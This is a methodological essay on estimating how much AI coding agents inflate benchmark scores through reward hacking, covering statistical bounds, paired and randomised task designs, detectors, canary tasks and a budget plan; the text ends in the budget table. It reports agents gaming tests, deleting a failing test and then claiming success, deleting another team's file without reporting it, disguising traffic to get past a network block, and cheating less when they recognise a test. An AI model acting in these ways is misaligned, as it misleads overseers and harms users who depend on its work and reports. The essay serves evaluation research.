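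Rajan's review of training data suggests that both hacks and honest mistakes can pass tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from a collection that researchers had used to train another coding agent. A language model judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One patch detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table, which is plainly a hack. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 language components it should have, which could be an ordinary oversight.

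An ability score should exclude both hacked passes and honest but wrong solutions that pass, but a developer worried about the agent's conduct needs to separate the two. In the worked example, suppose the weak checks accepted honest but wrong solutions in 4% of the runs on hackable tasks. Then 4 of the 16 points in the adjusted gap would reflect mistakes, and at most 12 would reflect hacking. To find the split, someone has to read a sample of the passing runs.

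## What if the trusted tasks cannot stand in for the rest?

Reweighting the trusted tasks by difficulty removes only the bias that comes from difficulty. People usually harden the tasks whose results are easy to check, such as a function with one right answer for every input. Those tasks also tend to have precise descriptions, which help an honest agent. A request to make a confusing module easier to maintain is harder to check and also harder to get right. If nobody recorded how precise each description was, the evaluator can't adjust for it.

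Suppose the agent in the worked example solves 70% of tasks with precise descriptions and 40% of tasks with vague ones, even when the tasks have the same difficulty rating. Suppose also that 75% of the unhackable tasks have precise descriptions, but only 50% of the hackable ones do. Without hacks, the agent would solve 62.5% of the unhackable tasks and 55% of the hackable ones. The adjusted gap would then be 7.5 points too small, and the error could not be detected from the pass rates.

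A detector's error rates on the trusted tasks may not hold for the rest either. Dobi and colleagues point out that if risky or widely seen posts are also harder to judge, a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates. Pinterest therefore measures its labelling model's errors on a random subsample of the same posts it uses to estimate the violation rate.

The agent may also behave differently on the trusted tasks. It may hack more when a test is plainly faulty, as Codex did on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, or less when it recognises that someone is testing it.

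### Bounds that don't rely on the trusted tasks

Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski proposed a way to handle missing data without assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. The analyst calculates the answer twice, first giving the missing cases their lowest possible values and then their highest. The true value must lie between the two results.

In the example, the evaluator trusts the 118 passes on unhackable tasks but may have no evidence about whether the 560 passes on hackable ones were honest. The other 322 runs failed, and we assume that a failed check means an unsolved task. The agent honestly passed 118 of the 1,000 tasks if all 560 of those passes were hacks, and 678 if none were. The honest pass rate over all the tasks is therefore between 11.8% and 67.8%.

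This range is 56 points wide because 560 of the 1,000 runs have an unknown status. Running the agent on 100,000 tasks with the same mix would leave it just as wide. The evaluator can narrow it only with labels or with assumptions:

| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Quantity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the 560 passes | Honest pass rate, all 1,000 tasks | 11.8% to 67.8% |
| The detector flags 23.75% of the 560, with sensitivity between 0.42 and 0.87 and specificity between 0.90 and 0.99 | Honest pass rate, all 1,000 tasks | 36.7% to 57.8% |
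| Which 140 passes were hacks | Honest pass rate, all 1,000 tasks | 53.8% |
| Which 140 passes were hacks | Loophole-free solve rate, 800 hackable tasks | 52.5% to 70% |

The detector row uses the lowest and highest of the sensitivities used earlier, which were measured on *ImpossibleBench*'s repository tasks and on MALT. An evaluator who doesn't know which applies can still report the range. All these ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them by a few points.

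In the last row, the evaluator has found every hack but doesn't know how many of those 140 tasks the agent could have solved honestly. The range assumes that closing the loophole wouldn't turn any honest pass into a failure or any failed run into a pass. If 16 failed runs would have succeeded without a distracting hack, as in the paired example, the upper limit rises to 72%.

In the Cybench study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the average pass rate with no instruction about cheating was 41.5%, and the average rate of passing without cheating was 26.1%. They call the lower figure the solve rate, which treats every cheated pass as a task the agent couldn't have solved otherwise. That's too pessimistic, because some of the cheating they counted didn't help the agent. If the tasks had no loopholes, the solve rate would probably be between the two figures.

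Wide bounds can still settle some comparisons. If a second agent passes only 50% of the hackable tasks, counting hacked passes, its loophole-free solve rate is at most 50% under the same assumptions, which is below the first agent's minimum of 52.5%. But a third agent that passes 62%, with one pass in 20 hacked, has a range of 58.9% to 62%. This is inside the first agent's range, so either could be the better programmer.

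### METR's two scorings

METR estimates time horizons in much the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fit a curve that predicts how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Several people review any run flagged as a possible reward hack before settling its score.

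The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but neither is a strict limit. Even the low figure could be too high, because a hack that nobody flagged counts as a success under both scorings. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the high figure shows little more than that the result is beyond the range these tasks can measure.

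METR also tried discarding the cheating attempts, which gave 71 hours with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. This assumes that the model would have done as well on the runs it hacked as on the others. In the worked example, discarding the 140 hacked runs leaves 420 passes in 660 runs, or 63.6%. That is the loophole-free solve rate only if the agent could also have solved 63.6% of the tasks it hacked. If agents mostly hack when they are stuck, as Gui often saw, the figure is too high. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

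METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. To judge the model's ability, it used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks. This seems like the right response to such wide bounds, although it means the conclusion rests mostly on evidence from outside the evaluation.

The choice of scoring can also change a ranking. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, METR estimated the earlier GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 5.7 hours with hacks counted as failures and 13 hours with hacks counted as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours under the stricter scoring. GPT-5.4's time horizon is therefore less than half of Opus 4.6's if its hacks count as failures, but slightly longer if they count as successes. The second comparison is unfair to Opus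 4.6 unless its hacks also count as successes.

### How large a hidden difference would change the conclusion?

Worst-case bounds allow for hidden differences of any size, however implausible. A sensitivity analysis starts from the ordinary estimate and calculates how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn it. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did this for smoking, which some statisticians thought might only accompany the real cause of lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. For an unmeasured trait to explain that, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers.

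In the worked example, the gap between hackable and unhackable tasks was 16 points after adjusting for difficulty, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 24.5. Let δ be how much more often the agent would solve the hackable tasks than unhackable tasks of the same rated difficulty, with no hacks to use. Then

score inflation = 16 − δ

If δ comes from a trait that some tasks have and others lack, its size is

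δ = difference in how common the trait is × difference it makes to the solve rate

A δ of 7.5 points would bring the lower end of the interval to zero, and a δ of 16 would explain the whole gap. The table shows how unevenly the trait would have to be spread between the two sets.

| Difference the trait makes to the solve rate | Imbalance that brings the interval to zero | Imbalance that explains the whole gap |
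|---|---|---|
| 20 points, the same as difficulty in the example | 37.5 points | 80 points |
| 30 points | 25 points | 53 points |
| 57 points, as Aggarwal and Hu found for overspecified tests | 13 points | 28 points |

An unrecorded trait that matters as much as difficulty would have to be spread very unevenly between the unhackable tasks and the rest to overturn the conclusion. Overspecified tests are a much more serious threat, because they would only have to be 13 percentage points more common among the unhackable tasks. Aggarwal and Hu found a difference of 12 points between two well-known benchmarks. An evaluator who hadn't checked for overspecified tests shouldn't be confident that this agent's score was inflated at all.

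The number of hacks gives a further check. If the agent hacked 140 of the 800 tasks, inflation of 16 points would mean that it could have solved only about 9% of the tasks it hacked. The studies that closed the loopholes on SWE-Bench Pro suggest a share of about 70%. At that share, inflation here would be around 5 points, and hidden differences between the two sets would account for the other 11 or so. Those studies used other agents and tasks, so they can't give a precise figure for this one, but they make 16 points look implausible.

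The same approach works for detector errors. Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that the agent honestly passes at least half of the hackable tasks. The estimate is 52.5%, from a sensitivity of 0.80. Since the pass rate is 70%, the claim needs a hacked share of no more than 28.6%. With a specificity of 0.95, the corrected hacked share is

18.75% / (sensitivity − 0.05)

This exceeds 28.6% when the sensitivity is below about 0.71. The detectors in *ImpossibleBench* all had lower sensitivity than that on repository tasks, so the evaluator should measure sensitivity on the hackable tasks before making the claim.

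### Do rates from planted loopholes carry over to ordinary work?

When an evaluator plants a loophole in every task, the result shows how often an agent uses a loophole that is there. In ordinary work, many tasks have no loophole that the agent could find, so

share of ordinary tasks hacked = share with a loophole the agent can find × share of those on which the agent uses it

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured the second factor for machine-learning work. An agent gets training data and a public test set, and improves a program's score on the public test. A hidden test set then shows whether the improvement is real. In one of the three tasks, the training and public test sets contain records from the same entities, such as users, so the agent can look up a user's earlier values instead of finding a pattern that works for new users. In another, the training data contains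 near-copies of the test records with identical answers. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so real improvement on guessing is impossible.

Seven agents each ran 180 times, and two language models judged whether the final program was a reward hack. On average, they judged 57.1% of runs to be hacks. That average gives the three tasks equal weight, though the rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. The rate also fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. If agents exploited 57% of the loopholes they met in ordinary work, and one task in 20 had a loophole, they would hack about 3% of tasks. In Zhong, Segal and colleagues' audit of command-line tasks, models told to hack could exploit 16% of the tasks. If that share of ordinary tasks had a loophole, agents would hack about 9%.

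Some of the BaitBench hacks might be good work in other settings. For example, a company that wants predictions about its existing customers would want the program to use each customer's history. This defence is hard to sustain for the half of BaitBench runs that included a rule warning against overlapping entities, duplicates and other shortcuts. The hacking rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% with the rule, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

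BaitBench also shows that a detector's reliability can change from task to task. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of all runs (Cohen's kappa 0.87). But on the coin-flip task, one labelled 11.7% of the runs as hacks and the other 21.0%, and kappa was only 0.52. Agents on that task often read the test answers to choose between candidate programs, and the judges had to decide whether the final program depended on the leak. An evaluator who had validated either judge only on the other two tasks would have trusted it too much on this one.

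An agent can also have a low hacking rate because it did very little. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

The UK's AI Security Institute found lower rates when it tested five models on cybersecurity challenges in July 2026. It counted any shortcut to the goal that broke a rule or went outside the task's scope, such as searching the web for the answer or escaping the sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs of each model:

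| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of these runs, but it hacked in 50.0% of its BaitBench runs and exploited a planted bug in 28% of its trials in Roth and colleagues' text games. Its rate varies far more between tests than the five models' rates vary within this one. The order of the models may also change between tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness, but here GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 1.5 points lower than GPT-5.4's, a difference that could easily be chance.

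The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers ordinary office and engineering jobs as well as planted traps. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the cases. An agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

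The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash's average would be widest if the model always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, and even then it would run from about 44% to 82%. The 0.8% is harder to generalise. A model would get that average if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of ordinary jobs, cheating in one of them would be compatible with some cheating in up to about a fifth of all such jobs. The scenarios also come from only 11 environments, so they are less varied than 25 separate jobs would be.

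### When the agent recognises the test

All of these rates come from tests, and an agent may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment with a planted loophole. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it.

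The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one line of text in one environment. A wider test would have cost too much, so peralice chose a line and an environment that seemed likely to show an effect, and calls the work very tentative after only a couple of days of research. Real tests seldom include such a line. It may also have worked as a warning that someone would check the agent's conduct, like the instructions that reduced cheating on Cybench. The experiment therefore shows that Fable 5.2 can respond to such a cue, but it doesn't measure how often the model cheats less because it has worked out for itself that it's in a test.

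That matters because the 34% may already include runs in which the model suspected a test. Let *q* be the share of such runs, and suppose the model cheats in 7% of them, the same as when told. Then

cheating rate when it suspects nothing = (34% − *q* × 7%) / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is zero, the rate is 34%. If *q* is a quarter, the rate is 43%, and if it is a half, 61%. Nobody measured *q* in this experiment, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how far a measured rate could understate the rate in unsuspecting runs.

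*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to see whether the model treated each situation as a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they found signs that awareness of being tested had affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader can't correct Anthropic's other results for evaluation awareness.

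Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It did not report full results from three staged scenarios, including one on blackmail, because the model often wrote that it was being tested (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic therefore did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

An agent that recognises a test may also hack more. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI, allows internet access so that it can test skills such as setting up software. *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) reports that at first, fewer than 1% of trials showed signs of reward hacking. Then Claude Fable 5 guessed that its task matched a published change to the photo program Immich and checked whether it could get online to read it. Snorkel AI tightened the benchmark in response. A loophole that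 earlier models rarely used can become a serious flaw when a new model infers that an answer probably exists, so hacking rates measured on older models may not apply to newer ones.

Planted loopholes may be especially easy to recognise. In peralice's unfinished benchmark of planted loopholes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a Terminal Bench task with accidental weaknesses, by moving work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed and tuning its code to the test cases. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does and is only better at avoiding obvious traps. On Gray Swan's scenarios, both models had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

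Low rates in tests are therefore ambiguous. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. There is no evidence that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. An evaluator could check by running the same scenarios with stronger and weaker signs that they are tests. If the rate barely changed, that would be some reason to trust it.

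### Counting misconduct in real sessions

Records of real work avoid both problems, because the loopholes occur at their natural rate and nobody has staged a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study. Language models judged whether the agent oversold its success or weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test that it was supposed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

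| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe evasion of monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

These rates can't be compared directly with BaitBench's 57.1%, because they cover only severe cases, meaning blatant and persistent misconduct, signs of malicious intent, or serious consequences such as pushing unreviewed code into a live product. They also don't measure reward hacking specifically, since most everyday sessions have no official check to pass. Deleting a failing test and concealing the deletion would count in both kinds of study. Copying a published fix would count as a hack on a benchmark, but in ordinary work it may be what the user wants.

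Real sessions lack trusted labels, so the detector problem returns. Zhang designed the judging rules mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and stricter rules usually miss more real cases. If the judge caught only half of the severe evasions and raised no false alarms, the true rate in SWE-chat would be 3.8%. Although both collections contain ordinary work, the rate in Transluce's own sessions would have been a very poor guide to the rate in SWE-chat. The data also can't be used to rank models, because each model handled a different set of sessions and the sessions weren't assigned at random.

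Developers also want to know how a model will behave before anyone uses it. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own final replies, and used an automatic system to label them. This tests the new model on realistic prompts, but it's harder to do for coding agents. A hack often takes many commands, each dependent on what the previous one returned, so the developer would have to recreate the user's code and tools as they were at the time.

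## How many tasks of each kind should an evaluation contain?

Comparisons between hackable and unhackable tasks are often flawed because evaluators have to use existing tasks. Someone building a new evaluation can choose how many tasks of each kind to include, and the best mix depends on which rate they want to measure.

Only runs on unhackable tasks help estimate the loophole-free solve rate. In the worked example, 200 of the 1,000 runs are on unhackable tasks, and they give a solve rate of 59% with a standard error of 3.5 points. If all 1,000 runs had been on unhackable tasks, the standard error would be 1.6 points. But those tasks also have to resemble the work the evaluator cares about, and hardening tends to make them less representative. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro, they discarded 33 tasks with weak tests because they had decided not to write new tests. The tasks they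 kept are cleaner than the original 731 but aren't a random sample of them.

To measure how often an agent hacks, an evaluator needs several kinds of hackable tasks, because an agent that hacks nearly every impossible task may hardly ever hack an ordinary one. Measuring score inflation requires both hackable and unhackable tasks. Calibrating a detector also requires some known hacks, which evaluators can get from impossible tasks and planted loopholes.

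### Dividing the runs

The standard error of the gap between the two pass rates is

√( *σ*<sub>H</sub>²/*n*<sub>H</sub> + *σ*<sub>U</sub>²/*n*<sub>U</sub> )

where *n*<sub>H</sub> and *n*<sub>U</sub> are the numbers of hackable and unhackable runs, and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). At pass rates of 70% and 59%, *σ*<sub>H</sub> is 0.458 and *σ*<sub>U</sub> is 0.492. With 800 hackable and 200 unhackable runs, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the 200 unhackable runs account for 82% of the variance. With 500 of each it falls to 3.0 points.

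An even split is nearly ideal when all runs cost the same, but unhackable tasks usually cost more. Let *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>U</sub> be the costs per run. One more dollar spent on unhackable runs buys 1/*c*<sub>U</sub> of a run and lowers the variance by about *σ*<sub>U</sub>²/(*c*<sub>U</sub>*n*<sub>U</sub>²). The same dollar spent on hackable runs lowers it by *σ*<sub>H</sub>²/(*c*<sub>H</sub>*n*<sub>H</sub>²). At the best split these are equal, which gives

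*n*<sub>U</sub>/*n*<sub>H</sub> = (*σ*<sub>U</sub>/*σ*<sub>H</sub>) × √(*c*<sub>H</sub>/*c*<sub>U</sub>)

If an unhackable run costs four times as much as a hackable one, the ratio is 1.07 × 0.5, or 0.54, so about 35% of the runs should be unhackable.

Most of the extra cost of an unhackable run comes from hardening the task, which the evaluator pays for only once. Dan and colleagues' engineers worked 404 hours, or about 38 minutes for each of the 642 tasks in the final set. Suppose this comes to $60 a task and a run costs $5. With one agent, an unhackable run then costs 13 times as much as a hackable one, and 23% of the runs should be unhackable. If four agents share the hardened tasks, an unhackable run costs 4 times as much, and 35% of the runs should be unhackable. With twenty agents, the share is 46%.

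These shares needn't be exact. At a cost ratio of 4, an even split of the runs gives a standard error only 4% larger than the best split does for the same money. If just 20% of the runs are unhackable, the standard error is 6% larger than with the best split.

### Opening the loophole at random

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when the two sets of tasks differ in ways nobody recorded, which more runs cannot do. The evaluator builds two versions of every task, one with the loophole open and one with it closed, and sorts the tasks into bands by difficulty. Within each band, the evaluator randomly selects half of the tasks to give the agent with the loophole open and gives it the rest with the loophole closed. Vague descriptions, overspecified tests and any trait the evaluator hasn't thought of are then equally likely to fall in either half. The loophole-free solve rates of the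 two halves differ only by chance, which the standard error already covers.

A random draw would have fixed the main problem in Rajan's comparison of 134 submissions by spreading the nearly impossible tasks evenly across both groups.

The difficulty bands protect against an unlucky draw and make the estimate more precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used public results from SWE-bench Verified to measure how much a score varies with the choice of tasks. For 40 tasks picked at random, the standard deviation was 7.1 points, and adjusting for difficulty lowered it to about 5.5. The bands can be based on earlier models' pass rates, even though hacks inflate those rates. Tasks are sorted before the draw, so a task in the wrong band is still as likely to end up open as closed.

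The evaluator should build both versions of every task before the draw. Drawing 200 tasks first and hardening only those would take less work, but some would turn out to be impossible to harden. Dropping them from the closed group would leave similar tasks in the open group, so the two groups would no longer be alike.

With several agents, the evaluator can give half of them the first draw and the other half its mirror image. If every agent gets the same draw, an unlucky draw shifts all their gaps in the same direction, no matter how many agents there are.

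Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike, but the two versions of a task still differ in everything the evaluator changed to close the loophole. An agent may lose access to documentation, waste time searching for the missing answer, or notice that something is blocked and behave differently. In one run with the network closed, Dan and colleagues saw Gemini disguise a download request as traffic to the one address it could still reach. An evaluator can reduce such differences by making the versions look the same. For example, both could contain a folder of the same name and size, with the task's solution in the open version and an unrelated project's solution in the closed one. If the agent suspects a test, however, it may hack less in the open version, and the gap between the versions will understate the inflation in ordinary use.

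The checks in the closed version may also reject valid work, and even expert repair can leave a loophole open. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, once seeing only what the agent sees and once also seeing the tests. Wrong patches passed on 23 of the tasks. One of these patches was a "query rewriter" that consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Running every task both ways

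Once both versions exist, the evaluator can also run the agent on both. Each task is then compared with itself, which removes the differences between tasks entirely. Suppose the agent passes 18% of tasks only with the loophole and 2% only without it. The inflation estimate is 16 points, and its standard error over *n* tasks is

√( (0.18 + 0.02 − 0.16²)/*n* )

| Design, 1,000 runs in each case | Standard error of the inflation estimate |
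|---|---|
| 800 hackable tasks and 200 unhackable ones | 3.8 points |
| 500 hackable tasks and 500 unhackable ones | 3.0 points |
| 500 tasks, each run open and closed | 1.9 points |

Separate groups of tasks would need about 2,600 runs to match the 1.9 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Wang that also found paired analysis to be several times more powerful.

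The standard error of 1.9 points may be too low, since agents often get different results on the same task by chance. If chance moved another 5% of tasks in each direction, the standard error would be 2.3 points, still below 3.0. Results on SWE-Bench Pro Verified provide some evidence that 18% and 2% are realistic. The 186 losses and 15 gains over 731 tasks would give a standard error of 1.7 points.

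*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for checking whether a gap could be due to chance. The test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If *b* tasks changed in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*). If the changes were due to chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the example, 90 tasks changed one way and 10 the other, so the statistic is about 62.

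Running tasks both ways requires that the agent remember nothing between runs. Otherwise an answer it read in the open version will help it in the closed one. If the evaluator can't reset the agent's memory, random assignment is the better design, because the agent then sees each task only once. Even then, a habit of hacking can carry over from one task to the next. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden solution file available and their memory of earlier games intact. The models often played several games before they first opened the file, but once they had, they almost always opened it again.

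### Repeated runs

Repeated runs of one task add less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. If the evaluator runs each task *m* times and results on the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with independent runs. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 500 runs on 100 tasks give about as much precision as 167 independent runs.

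Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation by running agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning questions that require tools. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would give as much information as about 226 independent runs at the lowest correlation and 122 at the highest. Coding tasks may differ, so an evaluator should estimate the correlation from a pilot.

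This mistake is easy to make when calculating a standard error. One formula from Mustahsan and colleagues divides by the total number of runs, as if they were independent. For an agent that passes 70% of the time, it gives a standard error of 2.0 points for those 500 runs, but the correct figure at a correlation of 0.5 is 3.5 points. The mistake seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

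For a fixed number of runs, then, it is best to use as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each can have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. But this counts only the cost of runs. When each new task also has to be hardened, some repetition pays. The best number of runs per task is

*m* = √( (cost of preparing a task / cost of a run) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* )

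If each task costs $60, each run costs $5, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the optimal number of runs per task is about 3.5. For the same money, three runs per task give a variance 23% lower than one run per task.

### Tasks from the same repository

Tasks from one repository also resemble each other, though much less than repeated runs of one task do. Qiu compared sets of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score's standard deviation was 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random from the whole benchmark, and 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two repositories. The two-repository sets gave a score about as precise as 26 randomly chosen tasks would.

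The effect grows with the number of tasks per repository. For a typical submission, Qiu found a correlation of 0.034 between tasks from the same repository. For conclusions about repositories in general, 200 tasks from two repositories therefore give only about as much information as 46 independent tasks, while 200 from ten repositories give about as much as 122. Qiu's data cover only solve rates, and hacks may cluster more strongly than solutions because tasks from one repository often share a scoring script and its loopholes.

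An evaluator should deal with this before running anything, because it is hard to correct afterwards. The usual remedy is to resample whole repositories when computing the interval, but Qiu found that 95% intervals computed this way contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from just two repositories. Planning ahead takes little work where public results exist. Qiu used the results of ten earlier submissions to predict the loss of precision for 119 others, and the predictions were within 3% in the median case as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Predictions from three earlier submissions were nearly as accurate.

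### When no hacks turn up

If an agent hacks in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no hacks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. Finding no hacks in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%.

Luo and colleagues found no confirmed violations on the 96 SWE-Bench Pro tasks they compared for GPT-6 Astra, but violations could still occur on up to about 3% of such tasks. The same rule applies to labelling tasks as unhackable. Rajan had an agent try once to cheat on each of 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science. It failed every time, but it might still be able to hack up to 5% of similar tasks in one attempt.

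The runs have to be independent for this to work. If the 300 runs were five attempts at each of 60 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, they would be equivalent to about 100 independent runs and the limit would be 3%.

Measuring the rate of a rare hack takes far more runs than most evaluations include. If an agent hacks once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one hack. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs.

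### Canary tasks

Including tasks that are very easy to hack, called canaries, can produce more hacks from fewer runs. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, proposes testing whether canaries in an evaluation can reveal that a model is learning to hack during training. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a secure check and a vulnerable one. For example, one vulnerable check skips all its tests if the program contains a certain phrase in a comment. A program counts as a hack if it passes the vulnerable check but fails the secure one.

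That rule also flags unintentional mistakes. In the training run that EleutherAI describes, many of the apparent hacks were buggy programs that passed because the vulnerable check tested too little. A canary should therefore have a loophole that a model would not use by accident.

EleutherAI's later experiments on the same collection suggest how canaries would perform, though they didn't test canaries directly. The researchers trained a model on examples of some exploits and tracked how often it used ten other kinds. At first it used them about twice in 10,000 attempts. Two kinds, including the comment trick, appeared at that stage, while four generally more complicated kinds didn't appear until much later. By the end of training, the model used an exploit in 61% of attempts.

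Suppose an evaluator had run 30 canaries once each at several points in this training, and the model had hacked them at its average rate for all ten kinds:

| Point in training | Attempts with an exploit | Chance that at least one of 30 canaries is hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.03% | 1% |
| Checkpoint 25 | 1.1% | 28% |
| Checkpoint 44 | 6.6% | 87% |
| Checkpoint 76 | 35% | Nearly 100% |

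Canaries with the easiest loopholes would probably have given a somewhat earlier warning. But this model learned from examples of exploits, and a model that discovers exploits through reinforcement learning may develop differently.

EleutherAI also tried to estimate the rate while it was still too low to observe, using a form of importance sampling. The researchers started the model off with a few words of reasoning that tended to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to have written those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, partly because the model was reaching its exploits another way. At one early point, the model's reasoning didn't mention cheating in 35 of 56 exploits. The method was better at predicting which kinds of exploit would become common, though the researchers say their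 test was unrealistically easy.

Whether a hacked canary signals other kinds of hack depends on the model. After training on some exploits, and without being told to look for others, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35%.

Evaluators can't use canaries to estimate the hacking rate on ordinary tasks, because the evaluators themselves chose how many loopholes to include and how easy they would be to find. For the same reason, canaries can't measure score inflation. A pass on a canary is also no evidence of ability, so evaluators should leave canaries out of the pass rate. An agent that doesn't exploit any of them may have recognised the trap, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to do when traps are obvious. Canaries are most useful for comparing versions of the same model over time.

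### A plan for $40,000

Suppose a team wants to measure one agent's score inflation and has $40,000 to spend. As before, hardening a task costs $60 and a run costs $5. We also assume that building an impossible task, a planted loophole or a canary costs $10, and that human review costs $25 per run.

| Item | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harden 350 tasks from at least ten repositories and keep the original versions | $21,000 | An open and a closed version of each task |
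| Have a strong model attack 100 of the hardened checks, three times each | $1,500 | Estimates how many closed versions can still be hacked |
| Repair up to 55 checks | $3,300 | Closes the loopholes that the attacks find |
| Run the agent twice on each version (1,400 runs) | $7,000 | Score inflation and the loophole-free solve rate |
| Run it on 100 impossible tasks and 100 tasks with planted, logged answers | $3,000 | Known hacks for calibrating the detector |
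| Run it on 30 canaries | $450 | A warning that can be compared with later versions |
| Review 100 open passes and 50 closed failures | $3,750 | The hacked share, and valid work that the strict checks reject |

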